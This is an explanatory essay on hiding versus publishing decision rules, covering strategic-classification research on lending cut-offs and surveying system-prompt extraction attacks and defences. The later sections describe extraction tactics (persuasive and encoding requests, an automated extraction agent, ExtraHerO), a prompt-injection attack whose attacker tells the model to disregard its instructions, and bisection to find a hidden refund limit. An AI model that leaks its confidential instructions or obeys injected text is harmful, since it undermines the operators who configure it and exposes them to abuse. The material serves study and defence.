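Ghalme and colleagues compare the same rule hidden and published, but a lender that expects secrecy to hold has no reason to use a rule built for publication. It can set a secret cut-off at 600 instead. If applicants then report their true scores, the lender makes no mistakes and nobody spends anything on faking, a better result than a published cut-off of 640 can give.

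The advantage of hiding the cut-off grows when people differ in their ability to fake. Suppose half the applicants can fake 40 points and the other half can't fake at all. With a published cut-off of 640, the lender rejects everyone from 600 to 639 who can't fake. With a published cut-off of 600, it accepts everyone from 560 to 599 who can. A cut-off in between produces some of both mistakes, and if scores are evenly spread, the total is the same anywhere in that range. A secret cut-off of 600 would avoid all these mistakes, as long as nobody reacted to it.

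Once word of the hidden 600 cut-off spreads, people with true scores as low as 560 start getting loans. A hidden cut-off of 640 fails instead if applicants know too little. Ghalme and colleagues show that a designer who knows exactly how people will respond to a hidden rule can account for their response, much as in the original game. Most lenders can't predict responses that well, because concealing a rule also makes it harder to predict what applicants believe.

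### Rules that people infer from earlier ones

Applicants often know last year's rule even when this year's is secret. Universities, for example, may publish earlier cut-off scores. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, modelled a designer who is still learning the right rule and updates it as applicants arrive one by one. Applicants can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones. The most recent of these has weight 1, the one before it *γ*, the one before that *γ*², and so on, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. The weights add up to at most 1/(1 − *γ*), which measures how long applicants' memory is. It is 2 for *γ* = 0.5 and 10 for *γ* = 0.9.

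The result also involves *k*<sub>in</sub>, the largest number of different starting positions from which people can end up looking the same. In the lending example, anyone with a whole-number score from 600 to 640 can show a score of 640, so *k*<sub>in</sub> is 41. Shao and colleagues proved that hiding each rule, rather than publishing it before people respond, can multiply the designer's mistakes by 1/(1 − *γ*) in some situations and by *k*<sub>in</sub> in others. They also give a method that multiplies mistakes by at most the product of these two numbers, apart from logarithmic factors.

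These penalties are large, but they depend on strong assumptions. The theorem counts mistakes for the worst possible sequence of applicants and a designer who cannot randomize the choice of rule. It also assumes that some rule in a known family would make no mistakes once people respond to it. A designer who already had that rule could use it every year and lose nothing by hiding it, because applicants could infer the current rule from past ones. The penalty arises because the designer has to learn the rule while people respond to outdated versions.

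The factor *k*<sub>in</sub> also arises from an assumption in the published benchmark that people who have no hope of acceptance leave their features alone. Shao and colleagues show that if such people may change their features anyway, the *k*<sub>in</sub> penalty applies to a published rule too. Under a hidden rule, people are prone to these pointless changes because they misjudge where they would pass. This part of the result matters less for a lender whose rejected applicants mostly leave their features unchanged.

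### Keeping people uncertain on purpose

A designer could also choose the rule at random. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) compares two ways of doing this when an opponent picks the hardest applicants. In the first, the designer announces only the odds of each rule, and applicants respond before the rule is drawn. No method can then guarantee that the designer's mistake rate will approach that of the best fixed rule. In the second, the designer draws the rule and shows it to the applicant, who then responds. With enough applicants, the designer's mistake rate can now get arbitrarily close to that of the best fixed rule, because the random draw protects against the opponent while showing the rule makes applicants' behaviour predictable.

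In these models, all effort is wasted. Uncertainty looks more attractive when effort is useful and the designer wants people to spread it over several tasks. The economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer studied how random reward schemes can reduce gaming and improve effort in such jobs. Suppose a call centre wants its staff to answer calls quickly and write accurate notes. It can check only one task, and pays a $100 bonus if the work it checks is good. Each task takes $30 worth of effort to do well. If the employer announces that it will check calls, the employee neglects the notes. If it announces that it will toss a coin at the end of the month to decide which task to check, doing each task well adds a 50% chance of the bonus, worth $50, so the employee does both.

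The scheme fails for an employee who finds notes harder, at $60 worth of effort, and would rather gamble on the coin. Staff who dislike risk may also want higher wages. The scheme hides only which task will count, because it works only if employees know that either might.

In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) applied a similar idea to acceptance rules. The designer announces several possible rules, including the real one, and a regulator limits how vague the announcement may be. People aren't told how likely each rule is and prepare for the worst, so they change their features only if they can satisfy every rule on the list. In one example, a firm says its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who are good at both can pass either test, while a candidate who is good at one may find that learning the other takes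 too much effort.

In a test on artificial data, a rule that ignored gaming made 62.9% of decisions correctly once people had responded to it. A published gaming-resistant rule reached 88.4%. Hiding which of two possible rules was in use raised accuracy to 94.5%, and hiding which of three raised it to 99.2%. This worked because no single simple rule could pick out the group of people able to satisfy several simple rules at once.

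On survey data about employment in Alabama, again with simulated responses, accuracy rose as the regulator allowed more vagueness and then levelled off, and the designer stopped using the extra freedom. Hikri and Rosenfeld also tested a designer who trained a rule for publication and blurred it afterwards. The rule's accuracy soon fell to 50%, no better than chance. This designer made the same mistake as the lender that hides its 640 cut-off, in a more complicated setting.

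In their model, hiding only the cut-off while publishing how the score works is equivalent to making features harder to change. This can discourage gaming, but it can't make the rule more accurate than the best rule would be if nobody gamed. For a given rule, a longer list of possibilities never reduces the effort a qualified person needs to be sure of acceptance.

### Publishing part of the rule

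Unlike Hikri and Rosenfeld's applicants, who plan for the worst case, the applicants in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) weigh probabilities. They start with shared beliefs about which rule is in use, and the designer can narrow these down with a statement that is true but incomplete.

Their results for a single score fit the lending example well. Suppose the lender's real cut-off is 620, and applicants think it equally likely to be anywhere from 600 to 680. Faking a point costs one fortieth of what the loan is worth. The lender has three options:

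- **It says nothing.** Each faked point raises an applicant's chance by at most one eightieth, which is less than it costs. Nobody fakes, and the lender wrongly rejects people from 600 to 619.
- **It publishes 620.** Applicants with true scores from 580 up can now reach the cut-off, so the lender wrongly accepts those from 580 to 599.
- **It says that the cut-off is between 610 and 640.** Within this range, each point adds one thirtieth to the chance of success, so anyone who fakes at all goes to 640 to be certain. Only people with true scores of about 600 or more can afford to. The lender makes no mistakes.

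Partial release works best here, but it leads some qualified applicants to fake points needlessly. A person with a true score of 625, for example, fakes 15 points. The lender also has to know what people believed beforehand. Cohen and colleagues proved that finding the best statement is NP-hard if those beliefs can take any form, and gave efficient solutions for evenly spread beliefs like the ones above.

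Some of the gains in this model come from leaving people misinformed. In one of the paper's examples, scores range evenly from 0 to 2, only people above 1.9 are qualified, and people will fake up to 1 point to be accepted. The best published cut-off is 2, but everyone above 1 can reach it, so 55% of decisions are correct. If people are instead 90% sure that the cut-off is 1.8, a designer who uses 2 and does not correct them gets every decision right. Most unqualified people who fake raise their scores only to 1.8 and are rejected. A designer could hardly repeat this for long, since those applicants would tell others that 1.8 was not enough.

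A more general result holds whatever form people's beliefs take. If the cut-off is at or above the true standard, disclosing nothing never causes more wrongful acceptances than publishing the rule, and publishing it minimizes wrongful rejections. A lender worried mainly about fraud therefore has a reason to hide its rule, whereas a scholarship fund worried mainly about rejecting deserving students should publish.

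### Making the data count for less

Designers can also discourage gaming in the open, by giving people less to gain from it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, modelled a designer who sets a reward, such as a credit limit, in proportion to an observed score *x*:

reward = *β* × *x* + a constant

People see this rule and raise their scores in response. A person's observed score is *x* = *η* + *mβγ*, where *η* is the score without gaming, *m* measures how easy the score is to manipulate in general, and *γ* is now that person's skill at gaming. If everyone had the same skill, the designer could recover *η* by subtracting the same amount from every score. When skill varies, a high score may come from a good borrower or a good manipulator, and a larger *β* makes the two harder to tell apart.

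Frankel and Kartik illustrate the result with a numerical example. Before anyone games the score, the *β* that best fits the data is 1. If the designer keeps updating the rule as people respond, *β* might settle at 0.7, where the rule fits the data it produces. The designer would do better to commit to a lower value, perhaps 0.6. People then game less, and the scores become informative enough that the best fit to the new data would be about 0.75, but the designer has to keep *β* at 0.6 anyway. Near 0.7, lowering *β* a little means the designer uses the data only slightly less well, and the improvement in the data more than makes up for it.

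This gives an operator an alternative to secrecy, but not every operator can use it. A bank that deliberately gave credit scores too little weight would lose ground to competitors that used them fully. A search engine with most of the market could use the approach because it faces less competition. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested a related method in a field experiment in Kenya.

### When effort improves the applicant

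All the lending examples so far assume that applicants who raise their scores become no more likely to repay. But some applicants really do improve, for instance by paying off a debt. To reward improvement, a designer has to know which features cause repayment and which are only correlated with it. In a survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) reports a proof by Miller and colleagues that designing rules that reward improvement is as hard as working out cause and effect.

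When people can improve, secrecy can do harm that the price of opacity doesn't measure. Suppose an applicant with a true score of 590 could raise it to 610 by clearing an overdraft. If she knows the cut-off is 640, she can clear the overdraft, fake the remaining 30 points and get a loan she will now repay. If the rule is secret, she may never learn that the overdraft was worth clearing. Openness can therefore benefit the lender, as it can benefit firms in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*. A designer can also advise each applicant without revealing the whole rule. Podimata describes work by Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez in which the designer publishes only explanations of what a person could change to be accepted.

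Advice from friends is a poor substitute for knowing the rule, because people tend to learn from others like themselves. Podimata's survey covers a model by Bechavod and colleagues in which groups learn a hidden rule from their own members and so reach different conclusions about what to improve. The table shows how this and the other main assumptions affect the choice of whether to hide a rule.

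| Assumption | Hiding the rule looks better when | Publishing it looks better when |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of faking | Faking is cheap for some people and impossible for others, so no published cut-off sorts them correctly | Faking costs everyone about the same, so a higher cut-off cancels it out |
| Whether effort also improves the person | Effort changes only the score, or people would put all of it into the one task that counts | Effort makes people better qualified, and they need to know where to direct it |
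| How well people can guess | Guesses are too vague to act on, and the designer chose the rule with this in mind | People act on guesses that are slightly wrong, above all guesses that are too low |
| Who can learn from others | Applicants cannot compare results, or the rule changes before they can use what they learn | Results spread anyway, but mostly among people with the right contacts |

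## Experiments that recover the text of system prompts

Applicants in the lending models have to guess a hidden rule from other people's results, but when the rule is in a chatbot's system prompt, a user can also try to make the chatbot repeat it. By 2023 people were posting what they said were the hidden prompts of Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot Chat, but readers could not tell a real prompt from one the model had invented. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) avoided this problem in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* by using hidden prompts whose text they already knew.

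"Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models" tested 853 prompts from three public collections on 11 models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2. The simulated attacker had 105 short requests to try, five written by the researchers and the rest paraphrased from those by GPT-4. Recovering one prompt cost less than a dollar, even on GPT-4.

They measured success in two ways. An exact match requires every sentence of the prompt to appear word for word in the attacker's guess. An approximate match requires

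length of LCS(prompt, guess) / length of prompt ≥ 0.9

where LCS is the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. Averaged over the three collections, the approximate success rate ranged from 68% for Alpaca-7B, a small early model, to 95% for the largest Llama 2. GPT-4 was at 86%. Exact matches were rarer, at 42% to 74%.

A real attacker has no original prompt to compare an extraction with, so Zhang and colleagues trained a second model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of each one was genuine. The method assumes that invented text varies between requests while a real prompt stays the same. For every model they plotted except Alpaca, more than 90% of the extractions that the second model rated highly were correct.

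They also tried Claude 3, whose prompt Anthropic had published. The extracted text was close to the published one but lacked three of its sentences and had one extra. Attempts in several languages all produced this version, so Anthropic may have changed the prompt in the meantime.

### Why models repeat their instructions

A model has to read its instructions to follow them. For the refund chatbot to apply its $80 limit, that number must be in its input, alongside the customer's message. Training has also taught the model to answer questions about its input. An order to keep the instructions secret is another sentence in that input, and it conflicts with the training to be helpful. Zhang and colleagues extracted Bing Chat's prompt even though it included an order to refuse to discuss the instructions.

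In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 and Llama 2 both leaked most of their prompts, even though they received special markers showing where the operator's text ended and the user's began. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same basic explanation for more recent systems, that models cannot reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted ones. A cap that exists only in the shop's payment system can't leak this way, because the model never reads it.

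*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the attacks into two classes. Persuasive attacks exploit the conflict between helpfulness and secrecy, for instance by claiming authority or appealing to a shared goal. Structural attacks put the request in a form that safety training did not cover, such as another language or an unusual output format. An attacker can spread either kind over several messages, starting with a small request and building up to larger ones.

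### An automated attack on 41 models

Zheng and colleagues used an AI agent to recover system prompts. The agent had 28 tactics, half of them single messages and half longer conversations, and at most 20 attempts per model. After each attempt, it updated its record of what had worked and chose the next tactic by a standard rule that favours past successes but gives a bonus to rarely tried tactics. The tactics stayed the same throughout.

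In January 2026, the agent tried to extract the system prompts of 41 commercially available models, and Zheng and colleagues counted it as successful on all 41. It succeeded on the first attempt with 85% of them. Extraction took an average of 4.8 conversational turns for models with secret weights, 2.4 for models with public weights, and 1.3 for fine-tunes (versions that other developers had adapted). With eight models, mostly from the GPT family, the agent succeeded only after it used a longer conversation.

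What counted as an extraction matters a great deal here. For most of the 41 models, nobody outside the provider knows the real prompt, so Zheng and colleagues measured whether the model's answers agreed with each other. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and calculated

consistency = ½ × (similarity of answers to the same tactic + similarity of answers to different tactics)

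A score of at least 0.7 counted as success, and the headline figure depends heavily on that threshold. The share of models that passed would have been 90% with a threshold of 0.75, 73% with 0.80, and 46% with 0.85.

### What agreement shows when there may be no prompt

Zhang and colleagues had also relied on agreement, but had tested it on models that definitely had a prompt. Zheng and colleagues reached their 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many providers. Developers who use such an interface normally write the system prompt themselves. A provider may add a hidden one, as Willison suspected with GPT-5, but *Just Ask* gives no separate evidence that most of the 41 models had one.

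A model with no system prompt, asked in two different ways what guidelines it follows, will probably reply both times that it is an AI assistant from a certain company, that it tries to be helpful and honest, and that it declines harmful requests. The answers agree because both come from the same training. In the worked example of a successful extraction in *Just Ask*, two answers likewise name the same company and the same general principles in different words, and their similarity is 0.891.

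Zheng and colleagues classed 68% of the extractions as "weak semantic", meaning they contained basic identity and generic principles. Another 29% contained specific rules and priorities. Only one model, Grok, produced actual prompt text.

Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer. A company is unlikely to credit a rival with its model in its own system prompt, so at least that part of the text probably came from somewhere else. Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to training data that contained other models' output. StepFun's Step3 named three different developers depending on how the agent asked, and still passed with a consistency of 0.77. The longest extraction took 11 turns with GPT-5.2-codex and ended with the agent asking for a template that the model could present as a fictional example.

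The 100% figure therefore shows that repeated attempts produced fairly consistent text from every model. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that, without a public original to compare against, their score measures agreement between attempts and not accuracy.

They have better evidence from products that certainly do have a system prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, hands some tasks to subagents with their own instructions. Another group had recovered those instructions by decompiling the product's code, and the agent's version of one of them had a similarity of 0.94 to the recovered text. Both versions forbid the subagent to create, modify or delete files. This is a specific rule that a model could hardly have guessed from general training. Three other products allowed similar checks, with more mixed results:

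| Product | Where the original came from | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code subagent | Decompiled product code | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Prompt published by xAI | 0.89 |
| Gemini CLI | Open-source code | 0.87 |
| Codex CLI | Open-source code | 0.67 |

The Claude Code result is better evidence about the accuracy of recovered text than about breaking secrecy, because the main assistant disclosed its own instructions when asked directly. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a larger test of chatbots with hidden instructions, a 2025 study that found 92.2% of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT vulnerable to extraction.

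Zheng and colleagues also planted a prompt of 1,168 tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words) and compared their agent with older methods. They found that automation can help an attacker, but that much of the text can be recovered without it. With three attempts each on DeepSeek V3, a fixed catalogue of handwritten attacks scored 0.95 for similarity to the original, well above the agent's 0.75. On GPT-4o, the hardest target, the agent scored slightly higher, at 0.73 to the catalogue's 0.70. On Claude Sonnet 4, a plain request scored 0.80 and repeating it didn't help, while the agent reached 0.89 after ten attempts.

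### How much an order to keep quiet helps

The same study tested whether adding protective instructions to a prompt makes it harder to extract. Four models received known prompts with no protection, with a short request not to share the details, or with a long warning that listed all the attack tactics. The average similarity between the extracted text and the prompt was 0.719 without protection, 0.676 with the short request (6.0% lower) and 0.587 with the long warning (18.4% lower). On Claude Opus 4.5, the short request made extraction slightly more accurate.

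These percentages are hard to interpret because the researchers built the test prompts from the descriptions that the models had given of themselves in the earlier experiment. A model that revealed nothing, and only described itself as it usually does, would therefore still produce something similar to the prompt. *Just Ask* does not report what similarity score such a model would get. If that score were 0.55, for example, the long warning would have cut the part of the score that reflects a real leak from 0.169 to 0.037, a reduction of 78%.

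An earlier version of the experiment included made-up passwords and similar secrets. These would have avoided this problem because no model could guess them. Zheng and colleagues dropped the secrets, saying that they "proved impractical to extract" and are rare in real prompts. This matters for hidden acceptance rules because the refund chatbot's $80 limit is more like a password than a promise to be helpful, since nobody could guess it from knowing how chatbots usually behave.

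Other researchers have had more success with specific secrets. The main result of *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* is in its title, and it comes from a capture-the-flag exercise, in which attackers try to extract a planted secret. The two findings come from different models, attackers and prompts, so neither disproves the other. Together they suggest that general principles leak from almost any model and that specific facts leak from many, but less predictably.

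### Longer prompts and hidden outputs

The prompts in the 2023 study were mostly a sentence or a short paragraph. Commercial prompts can now run to thousands of words and include tool descriptions, output formats and procedures. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much this added length and complexity affects extraction. They assembled 150 prompts in five levels of complexity, from personas of about 100 tokens to real commercial prompts of more than 4,000 tokens. The levels in between added output formats, tools, multi-step logic and finally defences against extraction.

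An older attack on GPT-4o did steadily worse as the prompts became more complex. It did worse still when software removed the model's reasoning and tool calls and showed the attacker only the final answer. Users of many agents that operate a phone or a computer see even less, only what the agent clicks or types.

To deal with this, Li and colleagues built an attack called ExtraHerO. It starts from an outline of what system prompts usually contain and tries to fill in one part at a time, using what it has already recovered to guide its next questions. It stops when new answers add little, and starts again from another angle when the answers appear to be made up.

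They judge an extraction by three measures. Fidelity is how closely the recovered text matches the original. Functionality is how closely a chatbot running on the recovered text matches the behaviour of the original chatbot. Adversarial utility is how much the text helps with a further attack:

adversarial utility = success rate with the extracted prompt − success rate without it

### When a high score means the opposite

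Many studies measure fidelity by counting the words a recovered prompt shares with the original, which can rank a wrong prompt above a correct one. Li and colleagues give an example in which the original tells an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. One candidate says the agent must refuse to do each of these things. Another gives the right instruction in different words and a different format. On ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, the reversed instruction scores 84 out of 100 and the correct one scores 27.

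The reversed sentence contains about 95% of the original's words in the right order, so it would pass the approximate test that Zhang and colleagues used in 2023 but fail their exact one. This kind of error makes a recovered acceptance rule useless, since "approve claims over $80" and "do not approve claims over $80" differ by only two words.

Li and colleagues prefer to measure what share of a prompt's structural keywords (such as tool names, special terms and constraints) an extraction recovers. ExtraHerO recovered 31% of the keywords on average over the 150 prompts, compared with 20% for the best older attack. A typical extraction from a complex prompt therefore misses most of these details.

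Some results were well above the average. One prompt instructed a warehouse chatbot to check an item's stock and, if fewer than ten units were left, to predict demand and reorder if it was high. ExtraHerO recovered the threshold, the tools and the order of the steps, and scored 100% for keywords. It also added duties that were not in the original, such as regulatory compliance and checks on suppliers' reliability. Keyword scores don't penalise such additions. An attacker who obtained this text would have the real rule but could not tell which of the surrounding rules were false.

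When Li and colleagues attacked an agent that operates a phone, an older method produced text with 74% embedding similarity to the original prompt but no correct keywords. They used a different embedding model from Zheng and colleagues, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, but the result shows that a score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean 70% of a prompt was recovered.

On six agents for phones, web browsers and desktop computers, ExtraHerO recovered between 4% and 77% of the keywords in the system prompt, depending on the agent. The older methods usually recovered none, including those that reconstruct the prompt from ordinary answers without asking for it.

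The functionality measure comes closest to testing whether the attacker has a working copy, but its chatbot test uses ten general questions, such as what the chatbot's role is and how it would handle an unsafe request. The measure compares the meaning of the answers and, for agents, also their actions. A copy of the refund chatbot with an incorrect limit of $800 could do very well on questions like these. Someone would have to submit claims near the limit and compare the decisions to find the error.

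### What a recovered prompt is worth to an attacker

Operators often argue that a leaked prompt makes their system easier to attack. Li and colleagues tested this with prompt injection, in which an attacker's text gets a model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. Their attack tried to make the chatbot print a harmless fixed phrase. It worked 13% of the time without any extracted prompt and 77% of the time with the text that ExtraHerO had recovered.

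Much of this increase may not come from the prompt's hidden content. One of the older methods recovered only 0.3% of the keywords, yet adding its text raised the success rate to 41%. That rise is more than two fifths of the total gain. Recovering more keywords also did not always lead to a higher success rate. A method that recovered 10% of the keywords led to a success rate of 71%, while one that recovered 17% led to 54%.

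The attacks also differed in their wording. Without an extracted prompt, the attacker ordered the model to disregard its instructions. With one, the attacker presented the phrase as a way of acknowledging the text that followed. This milder request might have worked better whatever text was attached. Attaching an irrelevant or invented prompt would have tested this, but Li and colleagues do not report doing so.

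The experiment is thus some evidence that secrecy protects a chatbot, but it doesn't show how much. The gap between 41% and 77% suggests that a good extraction helps an attacker more than a nearly empty one. However, even if an operator kept the prompt perfectly secret, an attacker could still invent a plausible one. Attacks also succeeded 13% of the time without any extraction, so the chatbot was vulnerable before anything leaked.

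Adversarial utility also doesn't measure gaming. A customer who learns the $80 limit can split a larger claim into smaller ones without hijacking the chatbot, so a leaked prompt can score zero on this measure and still cost the shop a lot of money.

### Rewriting the prompt

ExtraHerO also provides a second test of instructions not to reveal the prompt, with a more useful measure, the share of keywords recovered. It recovered 50% of the keywords from prompts without such an instruction, but only 15% when Li and colleagues added one. Overall similarity fell much less, from 81% to 73%. The instruction protected most of the specifics but left the gist recoverable, which may also have happened in *Just Ask*, where only similarity was available. Li and colleagues had not designed their attack to overcome the instruction, so a more determined attacker would probably do better.

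Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, examined how easily instructions to keep a system prompt secret fail. They wrote 80 prompts containing confidential details and kept the 46 that models refused to disclose when asked directly. They then presented the same request as a formatting or encoding task, and many models that had refused complied. Requests for a structured data format worked best.

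Their defence was to have a reasoning model rewrite each system prompt once, before use. The model turned a loose statement that something was confidential into explicit rules, including one that puts secrecy ahead of any request about format. The table shows how often requests for structured formats led to a leak before and after the rewrite.

| Model | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
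| GPT-4.1-mini | 98% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 96% | 43% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 96% | 76% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 74% | 11% |
| Mistral Small | 70% | 16% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 70% | 38% |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 54% | 20% |

On LLaMA-3-8B, rewriting made no difference to attacks that disguised individual letters. The results are also a best case for the defence, because Sahu and colleagues reran the same attacks without letting the attacker adapt to the new wording. However, they counted any partial or paraphrased disclosure as a leak, so the remaining leak rates are higher than they would be if only confidential details counted.

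*PSM* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite a system prompt many times and look for a version that leaks less without making the chatbot less useful. On one set of test prompts, the three models retained between 99.7% and 101.9% of their original usefulness. An operator can do this without access to the model's weights.

### Filtering the answers

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a filter that replaces the answer with a refusal if it contains the whole system prompt or a matching passage above a set length. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tried a strict version that blocked any answer sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. It cut the success rate of their original attack to 0% on all three models they tested, including GPT-4.

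They then changed the attack so that the model disguised its output in a way the attacker could undo. The smallest model was too weak to follow this request, so the filter still stopped nearly everything. On a mid-sized model, about 35% of prompts got through. On the largest version of Llama 2, between 68% and 80% did, depending on the collection. A more capable model can disguise text in more ways, so a filter that looks for matching words protects less as models improve. *PSM* notes the same weakness when an attacker asks for a paraphrase or a translation.

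Filters work better when they look for something specific. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, a filter that searched for known secret values let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the study eventually failed. Such a filter can protect a password in a prompt, although OWASP advises against putting one there at all. It is less useful for hiding an $80 refund limit. A shop can't block every answer that contains the number 80, which might be the price of a kettle, and its chatbot can reveal the limit without stating it by confirming that a $79 claim is fine and an $81 claim is not.

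*PromptKeeper* (2024) uses a statistical test, rather than word matching, to judge whether an answer depends on the hidden prompt. If it does, the system generates a new answer from a dummy prompt. The user gets a normal-looking reply instead of a refusal, because a refusal could itself be a clue. The operator has to run calculations for each system prompt in advance. If the prompt changes from customer to customer, the system must run them in real time, which adds considerable overhead.

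### Detecting the questions

The remaining option is to stop suspicious questions before they reach the model. This is hard because honest users also rephrase questions and ask follow-ups. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a detector that examines both single messages and how a user's messages relate to each other. It links each message to the most similar earlier one and uses a small neural network to distinguish the resulting pattern from that of a normal conversation.

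When one message in ten was an attack, AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attacks and wrongly blocked at most 3.4% of ordinary messages. PromptGuard and LLM Guard, two existing detectors that judge each message separately, caught only about 35% and 71%, respectively, of the messages from LeakAgent, an automated attack that learns from experience.

A false alarm rate of 3.4% can still be a serious problem, because attacks are much rarer in practice than in this test. Suppose the refund chatbot receives 10,000 messages a day and ten of them are attacks. AdvGuard would block about 340 honest messages along with the ten attacks, so 97% of its alarms would be false. In many of the tests the rate was below 1%, which would mean fewer than 100 false alarms a day. When AdvGuard's network flags a pattern, AdvGuard also blocks everything else the customer sends in that session.

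Nayan and colleagues also let two automated attackers revise their questions in response to the defended system's answers. They compared six conditions on four models. The ranges below cover both attackers and all four models.

| Defence | How it works | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 73–95% |
| Sandwich | Surrounds the prompt or the user's message with reminders | 22–93% |
| Output filter | Removes prompt text from answers | 0–19% |
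| Prompt obfuscation | Replaces the prompt with a version that is harder to extract | 0–4% |
| PromptKeeper | Regenerates answers that seem to leak | 0–1% |
| AdvGuard | Blocks suspicious questions | 0–1% |

The three best defences look impressive, but the four models tested were small, and one was GPT-2, from 2019. The 2023 filter experiment showed that results on weak models can be misleading. Nayan and colleagues also excluded attackers who spread their questions over several accounts. They rightly argue that this would make an attack more expensive, but accounts are often free.

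AdvGuard's pattern analysis starts only after a user has sent at least 30 related messages. Until then, AdvGuard relies on its single-message detector, which caught over 95% of attacks in some collections but only 69% in a separate test with ordinary conversations. The agent in *Just Ask* never made more than 20 attempts and usually needed one, so AdvGuard would have to rely mostly on this weaker detector against a similar attacker.

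Retraining a detector on the attacks it misses can make it worse for honest users by causing more false alarms. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) shows this for a related threat, malicious pop-ups that hijack agents as they browse the web. Before retraining, the attacks succeeded against two kinds of agent 91.5% and 87.0% of the time. Afterwards, none succeeded, but the share of harmless pop-ups that the detector flagged rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one kind of agent and 76.7% for the other.

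A customer who finds the refund limit by bisection would probably get past all these defences. The customer never asks for the prompt in the ten claims, the chatbot's replies don't quote it, and ten messages are too few for AdvGuard to analyse as a pattern.

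## Experiments that infer hidden rules from behaviour alone

A customer who finds the refund limit by bisection learns one number without seeing the prompt that contains it. Researchers have tried to recover much more from behaviour, including the general content of a prompt, secrets another team had trained into a model, and rules nobody had written down.

### Rebuilding a prompt from ordinary answers

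In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) asked whether a chatbot's normal answers contain enough information to reconstruct its system prompt. Their method, output2prompt, makes four harmless requests, asking the chatbot to describe itself in 16 short sentences, list 16 questions users could ask it, list 16 situations where it would be useful, and compare itself with ChatGPT in 16 sentences. A second, much smaller language model then reads all 64 items and writes the prompt that probably produced them.

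To train this second model, they collected the names and descriptions of 26,000 GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT that people publish in OpenAI's store, and had GPT-3.5 write a system prompt for each one. They used 25,000 of these synthetic prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, and also tested the method on 29 genuine prompts from the store.

The reconstructions usually matched the general meaning of the original prompts but not their wording. For synthetic prompts, similarity in meaning averaged 98 out of 100, while BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, averaged only 37. For genuine prompts, similarity in meaning averaged 90 and BLEU averaged 6. GPT-4o rated 99% of the reconstructions of synthetic prompts as likely to produce similar answers to the originals, but only 19 of the 29 reconstructions of genuine prompts.

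Here too, high similarity is weak evidence that the details were recovered. When the original prompts averaged 433 tokens, the reconstructions averaged 204 but still scored 97 for similarity in meaning. Output2prompt would probably recover that the refund chatbot handles refunds on recent orders, but it would recover the $80 limit only if the chatbot happened to mention it.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov give an example of a rule that their method would miss. A prompt tells a chatbot to act as a historian, but to become a futuristic technologist if the user enters the word "CHANGE". Anyone who doesn't know the word will recover only the historian part of the prompt. The refund chatbot's lawyer clause works the same way.

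It would be hard to stop this attack by looking for suspicious questions, because honest customers ask similar ones. Li and colleagues' tests on agents showed that long, complex prompts are a bigger obstacle to it.

### Testing whether a known prompt is in use

Sometimes a user already has a candidate prompt, perhaps from a leak or the operator's website, and wants to know whether the chatbot really uses it. In 2025 Levin and colleagues proposed a statistical test for this, called Prompt Detective. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, explain how it works:

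1. Put a set of questions to the chatbot several times, and do the same with a copy of the model that runs the candidate prompt.
2. Use an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers. Average the lists for each system and measure how similar the two averages are.
3. For each question, mix the answers from both systems, split them at random into two new groups, and measure the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
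4. Calculate how often a random split produces groups at least as different as the real ones:

*p* = random splits with similarity at or below the real value / all random splits

If both systems use the same prompt, the real split should look like any random one, so a *p* below 0.05 is evidence that the prompts differ. A higher value does not show that they match, because the tester may have asked the wrong questions or collected too few answers. The test can therefore show that a published prompt is out of date or false, but not that it is genuine.

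Kröger and Barkett used the test to look for changes over time. They simulated an operator that secretly alters its prompt to favour a religion or a conspiracy theory, and compared the answers before and after. Across 650 comparisons on four models, the test missed ten of 454 real changes and raised five false alarms in the 196 cases where nothing had changed. It worked even when the altered prompt told the model not to mention its beliefs and the questions covered only general politics. The most realistic experiment used xAI's published prompt for Grok 4, but included only one altered version of it.

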